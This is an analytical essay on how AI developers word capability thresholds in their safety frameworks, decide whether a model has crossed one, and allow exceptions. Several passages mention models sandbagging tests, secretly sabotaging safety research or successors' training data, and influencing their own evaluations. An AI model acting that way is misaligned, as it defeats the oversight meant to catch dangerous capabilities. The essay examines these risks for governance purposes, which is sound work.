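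Anthropic did not change the threshold for known weapons, which uses the phrases "significantly help" and "serious potential for catastrophic damages" in both version 3.0 and version 3.4. The vagueness of these phrases probably matters less than it seems, because the company already has protections in place for this danger and promises to maintain or improve them. Vague wording matters most when a company has yet to decide whether a threshold applies and would have to take burdensome measures if it did.

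### The top cyber tier, word by word

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold was in that position when OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28. The framework divides cyber capability into three tiers, and the top one, Tier 3, repeats the wording of the Critical threshold almost exactly. OpenAI calls the tiers "measurable thresholds", but Tier 3's description contains no number.

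A model reaches Tier 3 if it satisfies either of two alternatives. The table goes through the first one phrase by phrase. Under the readings in the middle column, a model crosses the threshold earlier than under those in the last column.

| Phrase | A reading that more models satisfy | A reading that fewer models satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented model" | With any tools a skilled attacker could build for it | With the tools OpenAI normally supplies |
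| "can" | Succeeds at least once in many attempts | Succeeds reliably |
| "of all severity levels" | Its exploits extend to the most severe level | It produces exploits at every level, in each system |
| "many" | Several | A large share of all such systems |
| "hardened" | Up to date, with standard protections | Defended well beyond the standard |
| "real-world" | A test copy of software people use | A live system that somebody is defending |
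| "critical systems" | Widely used software, such as browsers | Power grids, hospitals and military systems |
| "without human intervention" | Nobody guides the individual steps | Nobody helps at all, even with the setup |

Parts of the clause are clear enough. Experts can apply the phrase "functional zero-day exploits" by running an exploit to see whether it works and asking the software's maker whether it knew of the flaw. The verbs "identify and develop" require the model to find the flaw as well as exploit it, so a perfect score on a test that starts from known flaws, as ExploitBench does, would satisfy only half of the condition.

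The word "can" makes a threshold ambiguous when the threshold doesn't specify how often a model must succeed. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. An attacker able to make 50 attempts would say that the model can do the task, while an evaluator who made three would probably have seen no successes. OpenAI leans toward the attacker's view. It treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, which is sensible but leaves open how far above the bound the company should assume the model to be.

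Careful readers are most likely to disagree about the word "many". It could mean a count or a proportion, and OpenAI gives neither. OpenAI also does not explain what counts as one system. Two browsers built on the same underlying code might be two systems or one, and an exploit for a single popular operating system could affect more people than exploits for a dozen obscure ones. The examples OpenAI lists beside the tier mention discovering and exploiting unknown flaws but give no quantity.

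The tier below helps to interpret "hardened". It covers attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so Tier 3 presumably requires tougher targets, although OpenAI doesn't say how much tougher. The *Preparedness Framework* is more helpful than the newer document on the meaning of "critical", because it describes the harm OpenAI fears alongside the threshold: catastrophe from people "hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure". This favors the narrow reading, but the same passage refers to exploits "for all software", which favors the broad one.

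OpenAI's own paraphrase shows how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold by describing a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The paraphrase omits "critical" and the reference to severity, and it uses the reading of "without human intervention" that is easier to satisfy. A company writing for the general public has good reason to simplify, but someone who knew only the paraphrase would think the threshold was noticeably lower than someone who knew only the clause.

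The second alternative is that the model can devise and execute "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal. How strict this test is depends on what "novel" means. Most attacks combine known techniques, so if a new combination is enough, an ordinary professional attack may qualify. If the model has to invent a technique, few human attackers would pass the same test. The *Preparedness Framework* lists new zero-days and new methods of "command-and-control", meaning the way attackers direct machines they have taken over, as examples of novel operations. These examples suggest the stricter reading, but they appear only in the older document.

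Readers who look to the clause's purpose to settle these doubts will find that the two documents measure severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If "many" means enough systems to cause severe harm, nearly the same sentence should be easier to satisfy in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI may not intend this reading.

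OpenAI does not expect a threshold's wording alone to decide whether a model has crossed it. It describes its determinations as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. This caution makes an ambiguous threshold safer, because doubt leads to more protection, but no more predictable, because outsiders also have to guess how much doubt the company will tolerate.

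### Two years of AI progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had a similar problem, and the company tried to fix it. In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic wrote that a model would cross the threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This looks like one of the clearer thresholds because it includes a number, a historical period and a unit of time.

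Readers found two meanings in the threshold's wording. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that the phrase could refer to doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve, or to doubling the productivity of researchers. These are different because progress also depends on other inputs, such as computing power, so doubling research output does not necessarily double progress.

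The illustrative figures in Anthropic's footnote show how far apart the two readings are. In a normal year, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years in one would be 9 × 9 = 81. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and, generously, that this produces two years of efficiency gains in one, or 3 × 3 = 9. Computing power still grows only threefold, so the total is 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. Such a model would cross the threshold on the productivity reading but fall well short on the other.

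In Version 3.1, effective April 2, Anthropic chose the first meaning, a doubling of the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, which was the higher bar. Anthropic said that it had not significantly changed the substance of the policy, but acknowledged in its changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to reflect the underlying intent. It may well have meant this all along, but an outsider who had relied on the other reading for five weeks could not have checked. The episode is still a modest success for public wording, because outside readers spotted the ambiguity and the company corrected it before it had to decide a close case.

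The correction introduced new terms that readers could dispute. Version 3.0 compared progress with a past period, while version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions", which nobody can observe because AI is already contributing. Version 3.1 also required only that the doubling be plausibly and "substantially" attributable to automation. It added a separate way to reach the threshold, which applies if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

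The baseline matters when progress would have slowed without AI. If a year's progress would have fallen to a factor of 3, and AI brings it back up to the usual 9, then AI has doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 = 9. But the company is only keeping up its old pace. Under version 3.1, there was a good argument that this counted. The current text rules it out by requiring double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help, as well as double the expected rate. Anthropic acknowledges in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

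Later in 2026, Anthropic came close to the threshold, and even with a numerical limit of 2 it was uncertain whether the company had crossed it. Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) for August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

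METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic leaned the other way, though both organizations are expert readers and had much of the same evidence. Their disagreement probably came mostly from uncertain measurements rather than from the threshold's wording. Even a numerically exact threshold can fail to give a clear answer if the quantity being measured is an estimate whose margin of error is wider than its distance from the threshold.

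The wording also leaves unclear what has to cross the threshold. It describes "AI systems", but its test for acceleration concerns the pace of progress, and Anthropic can count what it expects as well as what it observes. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a system card stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. However, Anthropic's duty to obtain an external review depends on its concluding that a model "crosses" the threshold. If the company has crossed it but none of its current models has, a careful reader could argue either way about whether the duty applies.

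### When a test score is the trigger

xAI's reliance on benchmark scores avoids most of these arguments. If a company promises to act when a model scores above a fixed mark on a named test, two readers who see the same result will agree, and neither needs to know what "meaningful" means. The company also has less room to talk itself out of an inconvenient result. For legal certainty alone this is the best kind of trigger, and critics of vague thresholds should probably give it more credit than they do.

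The certainty applies to the score, though, and a score is an imperfect sign of the danger. A chatbot can answer difficult questions about viruses without being much use to somebody in a laboratory, and a test can miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI also uses performance levels, but only as an early signal. Before release, it runs quick tests with levels fixed in advance to indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold, and it notes that passing them "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

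A score alone is also less definite than it seems, because it depends on how hard the testers try. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model works through a problem in steps, and best-of-N, where testers keep the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability. But such choices could put the same model on either side of a fixed mark, so a numerical threshold needs to specify the test procedure as well as the number. Models might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI tracks this possibility as "sandbagging" and plans either to overcome it in testing or to assume a conservative upper bound, which would then count instead of the model's actual score.

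Anthropic's experience in its first year gives some support to both sides. Its original policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. The company replaced them with tasks it considered better, although the text could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first. It also reported finishing one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The delay made little difference to safety, and breaches like this lead companies to call precise rules a distraction. Yet Anthropic could find and admit the breach only because the rule contained a number, which a threshold worded as "significant" help does not.

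The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has found that companies do not explain how they arrived at some of their thresholds. OpenAI's one-fifth is an example. The *Preparedness Framework* explains that rapid self-improvement is dangerous because new risks could appear faster than the company's oversight can identify and deal with them. It does not explain why oversight would fail at five times the 2024 pace and not at three times or ten. Anthropic's "factor of 5" for the cost of replacing its researchers has no explanation beside it either. An unexplained number is still easy to apply, but readers cannot tell whether it is too high or, if the company later changes it, whether the reasons for the old figure still hold.

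### Why developers leave details open or keep them secret

Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. According to its 2024 changelog, predefined tests could miss new risks or indicate a crossing too early, and the best tests changed so often that having the Board approve them in advance was impractical. The company therefore stopped naming tests and required an affirmative argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. In the same revision, it dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between current models and the threshold, because the science could not support confident predictions about how large the margin should be.

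These are good reasons for not naming the tests but weaker reasons for leaving the threshold unclear, because a company can describe the dangerous ability precisely without specifying how it will test for it. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for new biological weapons does roughly that. The company also acknowledges a drawback of flexibility, which is that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and it hopes that its recommendations will become more specific over time.

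OpenAI is similarly frank about areas it knows less about. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. Readers can at least tell how much weight the company puts on each part, which is better than equally confident wording throughout.

Secrecy differs from vagueness because a company may know exactly what its threshold means and decline to publish it. Sometimes the company has little choice, as when OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it cannot publish a tested threshold for it as it can for biology. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact its Risk Reports to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public and preserve privacy. It must disclose that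 each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason.

Commercial secrecy seems to be the hardest kind to reconcile with a readable threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. The explanation is believable, because a rival would want evidence of how a company doubled its speed. But without that evidence, the public has no way to apply the words "double the rate of progress". Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

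Some experienced readers no longer expect the wording of a threshold to determine what a developer does. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expects a developer to modify or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically has not. He would still prefer companies to honor a threshold in the cases they think should not count. He credits developers with fairly good sense, but he bases his prediction on his opinion of the companies, and a newcomer could not have made it from the published thresholds alone.

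## Deciding that a threshold has been crossed

Most thresholds leave room for judgment, so a lot depends on how a company decides from its test results whether one has been crossed. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar processes. Staff run tests with cutoff scores set in advance, experts look more closely at worrying results, an internal group writes up the findings, and executives decide. The companies differ more in how much weight they give each step and in what they do when the evidence is unclear.

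### From test scores to a decision

The table compares the steps in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with those Anthropic followed for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic, for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with preset scores | Compulsory before a covered deployment; a high score indicates a possible crossing | A low score can rule a capability out; a high score cannot establish it |
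| Expert red-teaming | Optional, at the Safety Advisory Group's request | Main evidence on advanced biological weapons, along with trials on human participants |
| Outside evaluation | If OpenAI thinks it warranted, and "when available and feasible" | Outside testers took part, and outside experts gave their views on the final results |
| Internal recommendation | Safety Advisory Group | Testing teams write a report, and a separate team critiques it |
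| Decision | CEO or someone the CEO designates | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI calls the preset scores on its first-round tests "indicative thresholds". After reading the results, the Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside evaluator. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. High scores alone don't establish that the model has the capability, because OpenAI also weighs other evidence in its "holistic judgment", such as how sound the test methods were.

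OpenAI does not rank the kinds of evidence it considers. This is useful because the company could discount Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench when it suspected that the answers had leaked. But an outsider who knew every score still could not predict the determination, and would struggle to show that OpenAI had misapplied its rule, because hardly any combination of results would contradict it.

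Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 divides tests into two kinds. A low score on a "rule-out" test means the model is below the threshold, but a high score means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. "Rule-in" tests have higher bars and check for consistent, reliable performance, but even passing one does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, which depends on the totality of the evidence. At both companies, then, a preset score can establish that a model is below a threshold but is not enough by itself to establish that the model has crossed it.

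Anthropic made its testing more cautious by evaluating several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training, including some without safeguards, and counting the highest score that any of them achieved. But its staff were under time pressure and used Opus 4.6 to debug the testing software. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such access to influence its own assessment, but did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

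Executives decide how much weight to give an internal recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, can reject their advice and can decide without them. A Board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the Board can reverse them. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so overruling the group would leave some record inside the company.

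Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds to give itself time to prepare. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

### Who has to prove what

Courts deal with inconclusive evidence by giving one side the burden of proof. If a prosecutor cannot prove guilt, the defendant goes free, even if the judge has suspicions. A developer must similarly choose whether to treat a model as below the threshold until the evidence shows that it has crossed, or as having crossed until the evidence rules that out.

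Suppose a company sets its threshold at a score of 50% on a test of 40 tasks, and its model solves 17 of them, or 42.5%. The tasks are only a sample of everything the threshold covers, so the model's true success rate could be higher or lower. A rough 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of tasks. Here the interval is about 27% to 58%.

The company could show that the model has crossed the threshold only if the whole interval lay above 50%, and could rule out a crossing only if the whole interval lay below 50%. The interval includes 50%, so the company can do neither. Two companies could therefore report the same 17 tasks accurately and still act differently. A company that requires proof of a crossing will announce that nothing shows the model has crossed, and release it with its existing safeguards. One that requires a crossing to be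 ruled out will announce that it cannot do so, and add stronger safeguards.

On this test, the two defaults give opposite answers when the model solves 15 to 25 tasks. A longer test would narrow that range. But if the model kept solving 42.5% of the tasks, the company would need a test of about 167 tasks to rule out a crossing, which is a lot if a specialist has to write and check each one.

Opus 4.6 came about as close to a preset score of 50%. It solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard software engineering tasks, or 47%. The same formula gives an interval of roughly 33% to 62%, although Anthropic averaged over ten runs, which narrows it somewhat. Anthropic reported that the model was below the preset score. This made little practical difference, because the company had already taken the measures tied to that score.

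The interval also covers only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the test. In a different test, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard tools and 427 times faster with experimental ones. Someone who used only the standard tools would have badly underestimated the model, however many times they repeated the test.

The better default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who bears it. If a company wrongly concludes that a model is below a threshold, outsiders bear much of the risk. If it wrongly concludes that the model has crossed, the company loses money and its customers lose access to something useful. When the possible harm is a pandemic, that is a good argument for requiring the company to rule out that the model has crossed. But ruling this out gets harder as models improve. If no test can show that a capable model is below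 the threshold, the company will have to treat every new model as having crossed, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between them.

OpenAI leans toward treating a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out. It did so with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity and, at first, with Astra. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives such caution only as an example and does not commit OpenAI to it in every case. The *Preparedness Framework* contains no general rule about who bears the burden of proof.

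Anthropic has been more explicit about the burden of proof, since its 2024 policy required an affirmative argument that a model was below the threshold. In May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for known weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards without deciding whether the model had crossed that threshold.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of sixteen

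Nine months later, Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for AI research. Its policy at the time set that threshold at the ability to "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed it.

By then, Anthropic's automated tests were little help in ruling out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, because the model scored too high on them. The company's February *Risk Report* recorded a score of 0.613 on a set of research tasks where the designer had judged 0.6 equivalent to an entry-level researcher. A high score on a rule-out test does not show that a model has crossed the threshold, so Anthropic needed other evidence and relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff.

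The survey asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6, given better tools, could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", some of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. The final count of positive answers was 0 out of 16. The survey decided the question, although it was the evidence for which Anthropic had not set a score in advance.

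METR examined this reasoning at Anthropic's invitation. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have been the same if all sixteen people had thought the chance was 40%. The survey therefore asked them whether a crossing was more likely than not, but Anthropic was using their answers to rule one out.

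METR also criticised the survey for introducing its main question by asking about capabilities "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low answers. It criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) adds that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and one never answered directly.

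METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The determination was therefore probably correct. But by METR's account, the published evidence would have looked much the same if there had been a substantial chance that the determination was wrong, which is a problem for non-arbitrariness even if it was correct.

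Anthropic was open about much of this, writing in the system card that it was in a "gray zone" and that the margin to the threshold was unclear. On its policy page, it acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Such a report assesses whether a model might secretly undermine the organizations that use it, for example by tampering with safety research or the training data of its successors, and explains what the developer has done to prevent this. Anthropic published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10.

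A model that crossed the threshold would have needed two safeguards: protection against theft at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 already had the first, and Anthropic designed its sabotage report to meet the standard for the second. An error in the determination would therefore have changed little, which makes this a good way to handle a doubtful case. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought that the system for deciding this "has broken down". He added that every other company's system was worse.

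Anthropic added no equivalent of the sabotage report for biology, although its automated biology tests had also stopped being informative. It also judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold for giving substantial help to state weapons programs, but reported "a substantial degree of uncertainty".

One explanation is that the evidence on biology was better. In one trial, participants who used the model did about twice as well on a creative biology task as those without it, but experts did not generally consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, experts who used Opus 4.6 to write laboratory protocols still made critical errors that left the protocols unworkable. The other explanation is that the safeguards for biology would have been harder to put in place. Crossing that threshold would have required ASL-4 safeguards, which, as GovAI notes, Anthropic never clearly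 defined. One model is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but the company took the precaution that was ready and practical.

### Less confidence, same answer

During 2026, Anthropic continued to find that its models were below the next threshold, but it expressed doubt about the finding. The threshold for AI research changed in late February from replacing an entry-level researcher to doubling the pace of progress, so the rows on AI research do not all use the same standard.

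| Date | Subject | Area | Finding | Anthropic's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | AI research | Below | "Gray zone" |
| June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | New biological and chemical weapons | Below | Much less clear than for earlier models |
| August | Risk Report | AI research | Below | "Less confident" than before |
| September | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | New biological and chemical weapons | Below | "Some uncertainty" |
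| November | Mythos 5.2 | AI research | Below | "Uncertain" |

The June entry comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. SiliconANGLE quotes the August assessment. A commentary for security professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), attributes the lower confidence to the best task-based tests no longer being informative.

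This pattern does not show that any of the findings was wrong. Ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold gets harder as the model approaches it, and outside testing sometimes supported Anthropic. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, for example, were consistent with the company's view that its risk from automated AI research was low. But the burden of proof seems to have moved. In 2024, Anthropic had to argue that a model was comfortably below a threshold, whereas by late 2026 it could find a model below the threshold while admitting that it was unsure.

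Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a September result in which a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test seemed too easy and measured influence over simulated people. These are good reasons not to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, but they are equally good reasons to think the test could not rule out a crossing. With Opus 4, being unable to rule out a crossing had been enough for Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards.

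### The incentive not to declare a crossing

The developer also bears the consequences of a crossing, so it has a reason to find that none has occurred. According to GovAI, Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. This discouraged the company from declaring a crossing and could have misled the public about the risk.

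This incentive can affect a determination even if nobody lies. A determination involves many small choices, such as which employees to survey, whom to contact again and whether to call a high score inconclusive. Even if each choice is reasonable, together they can favor the answer that is cheaper for the developer. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately surveyed a wider group than the heavy users it had asked before. It explained that heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people with less experience of a model know less about what it can do.

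The main reply is that developers do sometimes declare a crossing early, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. Astra is the stronger evidence because the *Preparedness Framework* calls for a halt to further development of a model at a Critical threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI disclosed that Astra might meet such a threshold while the evidence was still preliminary. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Hugging Face breach also contributed to the slowdown, which weakens the reply somewhat.

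Early declarations are weaker evidence of caution when the safeguards are already in place. A company that declared early only when doing so imposed little burden would still build up an impressive list of cautious decisions. Outsiders can learn more from cases where the burden is large, but there have been few of them.

A company can also have reasons to declare a crossing, such as signaling to customers and investors that its model is powerful. When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its AI research threshold, the crossing committed it to much less than it would have under the old policy. According to GovAI's summary of the February rewrite, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and its main promise on reaching the threshold was to pursue safety goals that it described as "no hard commitments".

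Making the consequences of crossing a threshold less burdensome makes it easier for a developer to admit that it has crossed one. GovAI preferred this to retaining commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice, although it worried that the company would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The alternative is to keep the burdensome consequences and let someone who does not bear them decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

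## Checking what must follow, and the exceptions

Once a developer determines that a model has crossed a threshold, the "then" half of the if-then commitment applies. It may have promised a particular safeguard, a result, a report or a halt, and outsiders can check some of these much more easily than others.

### Four kinds of promise

When a policy specifies a measure, an outsider could check whether it is in place. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones. These include classifiers (separate AI filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding ways around a system's defenses. An independent tester could try to get past the filters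 and report the result.

A goal, such as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, describes a result and leaves the means open. Two experts could agree on how well each of a model's safeguards works and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough. Goals do have an advantage over lists, because a company can't meet a goal by installing safeguards that turn out not to work.

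Some thresholds lead only to a report. At its sabotage threshold, Anthropic promises to describe its systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to be able to argue that the systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but does not guarantee this. It would still keep its promise if it honestly reported that the risk was very high.

The last kind is a duty to stop releasing or developing a model. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, but only insiders can easily see whether it has stopped training one.

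| Consequence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified measure | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons | Lists of example safeguards, from which OpenAI chooses | Recommended levels of security against theft |
| Goal | Safety projects at the AI research threshold | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A written case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
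| Report only | Risk Reports on systems that could commit sabotage | None | Aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |
| Stop | Delays that depend on what competitors are doing | No release at High without adequate safeguards; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified them | No general release until internal governance bodies accept the written case |

Most of the duties to stop depend on whether the developer has met a goal. OpenAI must hold back a model that reaches its High threshold until the safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI decides when they are. The promise is still useful because staff who think the safeguards are inadequate can cite it. But when the company releases a model, outsiders learn only that its leaders considered the safeguards adequate.

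It is unclear whether Anthropic would breach its policy if it missed one of its targets for the AI research threshold. The policy states that the company "will" complete ambitious security projects and make its internal testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs together. It also states that the company will reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from both people and models. Anthropic describes this part of the policy as a summary of "commitments" in a footnote. But in the introduction, it calls the same items plans that it expects to achieve, and it says that the goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document that sets out many of these items, are "not hard commitments".

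The goals have had some effect. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the planned security projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. It is easy to check whether a project has launched, but not whether Anthropic has reached the "unprecedented levels of security" that the projects are meant to explore.

Even when a Risk Report describes a specific safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep to that description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Codes for listed companies often use a similar approach, known as "comply or explain". It works fairly well when readers can act on a bad explanation, as shareholders can by selling their shares. People who bear the risk from an AI model don't have that option, and because Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, they may learn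 of a change long after it happened.

### When the upper tier is blank

Anthropic could be quite specific when it knew how to build the safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined the ASL-3 security standard partly by the attackers the safeguards had to withstand, which included criminal hackers, terrorist organizations and corporate spies, but not state programs that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected meeting the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees.

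The same version set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately:

1. Executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance.
2. If those were not possible, Anthropic would replace a deployed model with a less capable one, or delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the problem was security.
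3. It would pause training of any equally or more capable model until the security standard was in place.

All these steps concerned ASL-3. Anthropic planned to add details "in a future update" about the ASL-4 safeguards tied to its threshold on state weapons programs. It promised to do so before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold, but the next major version, in February 2026, stopped using AI Safety Levels for future models. Anthropic had therefore attached its most precise duties to the level it was ready for, without specifying the safeguards for the more dangerous level.

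If a company waits until a model crosses a capability threshold to write the safeguard standard that then applies, outsiders have nothing meaningful to check at any stage. Before the crossing, experts cannot judge whether the safeguards would be strong enough or whether the company is preparing them quickly enough. Afterwards, the company writes the standard knowing what the model can do, which safeguards are ready and how much a delay would cost, so it will almost certainly comply with what it writes.

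OpenAI's framework also left the standard for its upper tier unwritten, but by default development halts until the company writes it. This is considerably better, because the company has a reason to write the standard early and staff know what to do if it hasn't. The weakness is that OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard itself, and it does not have to publish the standard before relying on it. With Astra, it announced the threshold crossing and judged the safeguards sufficient in the same post.

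Developers can reasonably defend leaving upper tiers open. Anthropic found that listing controls for future capability levels was "overly rigid", and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should make and the attackers that argument should cover. Some safeguards may also be impossible to build. GovAI reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, believes nobody can currently achieve the highest of the five security levels that RAND, a research organization, has defined for AI models. A commitment to reach that level would therefore amount to a commitment to stop. Demanding the impossible is one of the faults on Fuller's list, so a company should say openly when a commitment means a halt.

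Describing the attackers is a good compromise, because experts can design tests around them even if nobody yet knows which controls will work. Version 3.4 does this well for AI research, calling for protection against the best-resourced attackers and against malicious insiders, including the company's own CEO. This is the policy's clearest account of what should happen at that threshold, but it isn't binding. It is in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

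### From extreme emergency to industry-wide recommendation

A company that has specified a consequence may still allow itself exceptions. Anthropic's competitor clause began as a narrow exception and became broader with each major version.

The first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI, the example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless stopped, in a situation where AI would help with the defense. Few people would expect ordinary competition between companies to create those conditions.

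The second version was much broader. It applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and a forecast that it would pass the threshold was enough. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote to the paragraph on amending the policy, where a reader looking up the safeguards could easily miss it.

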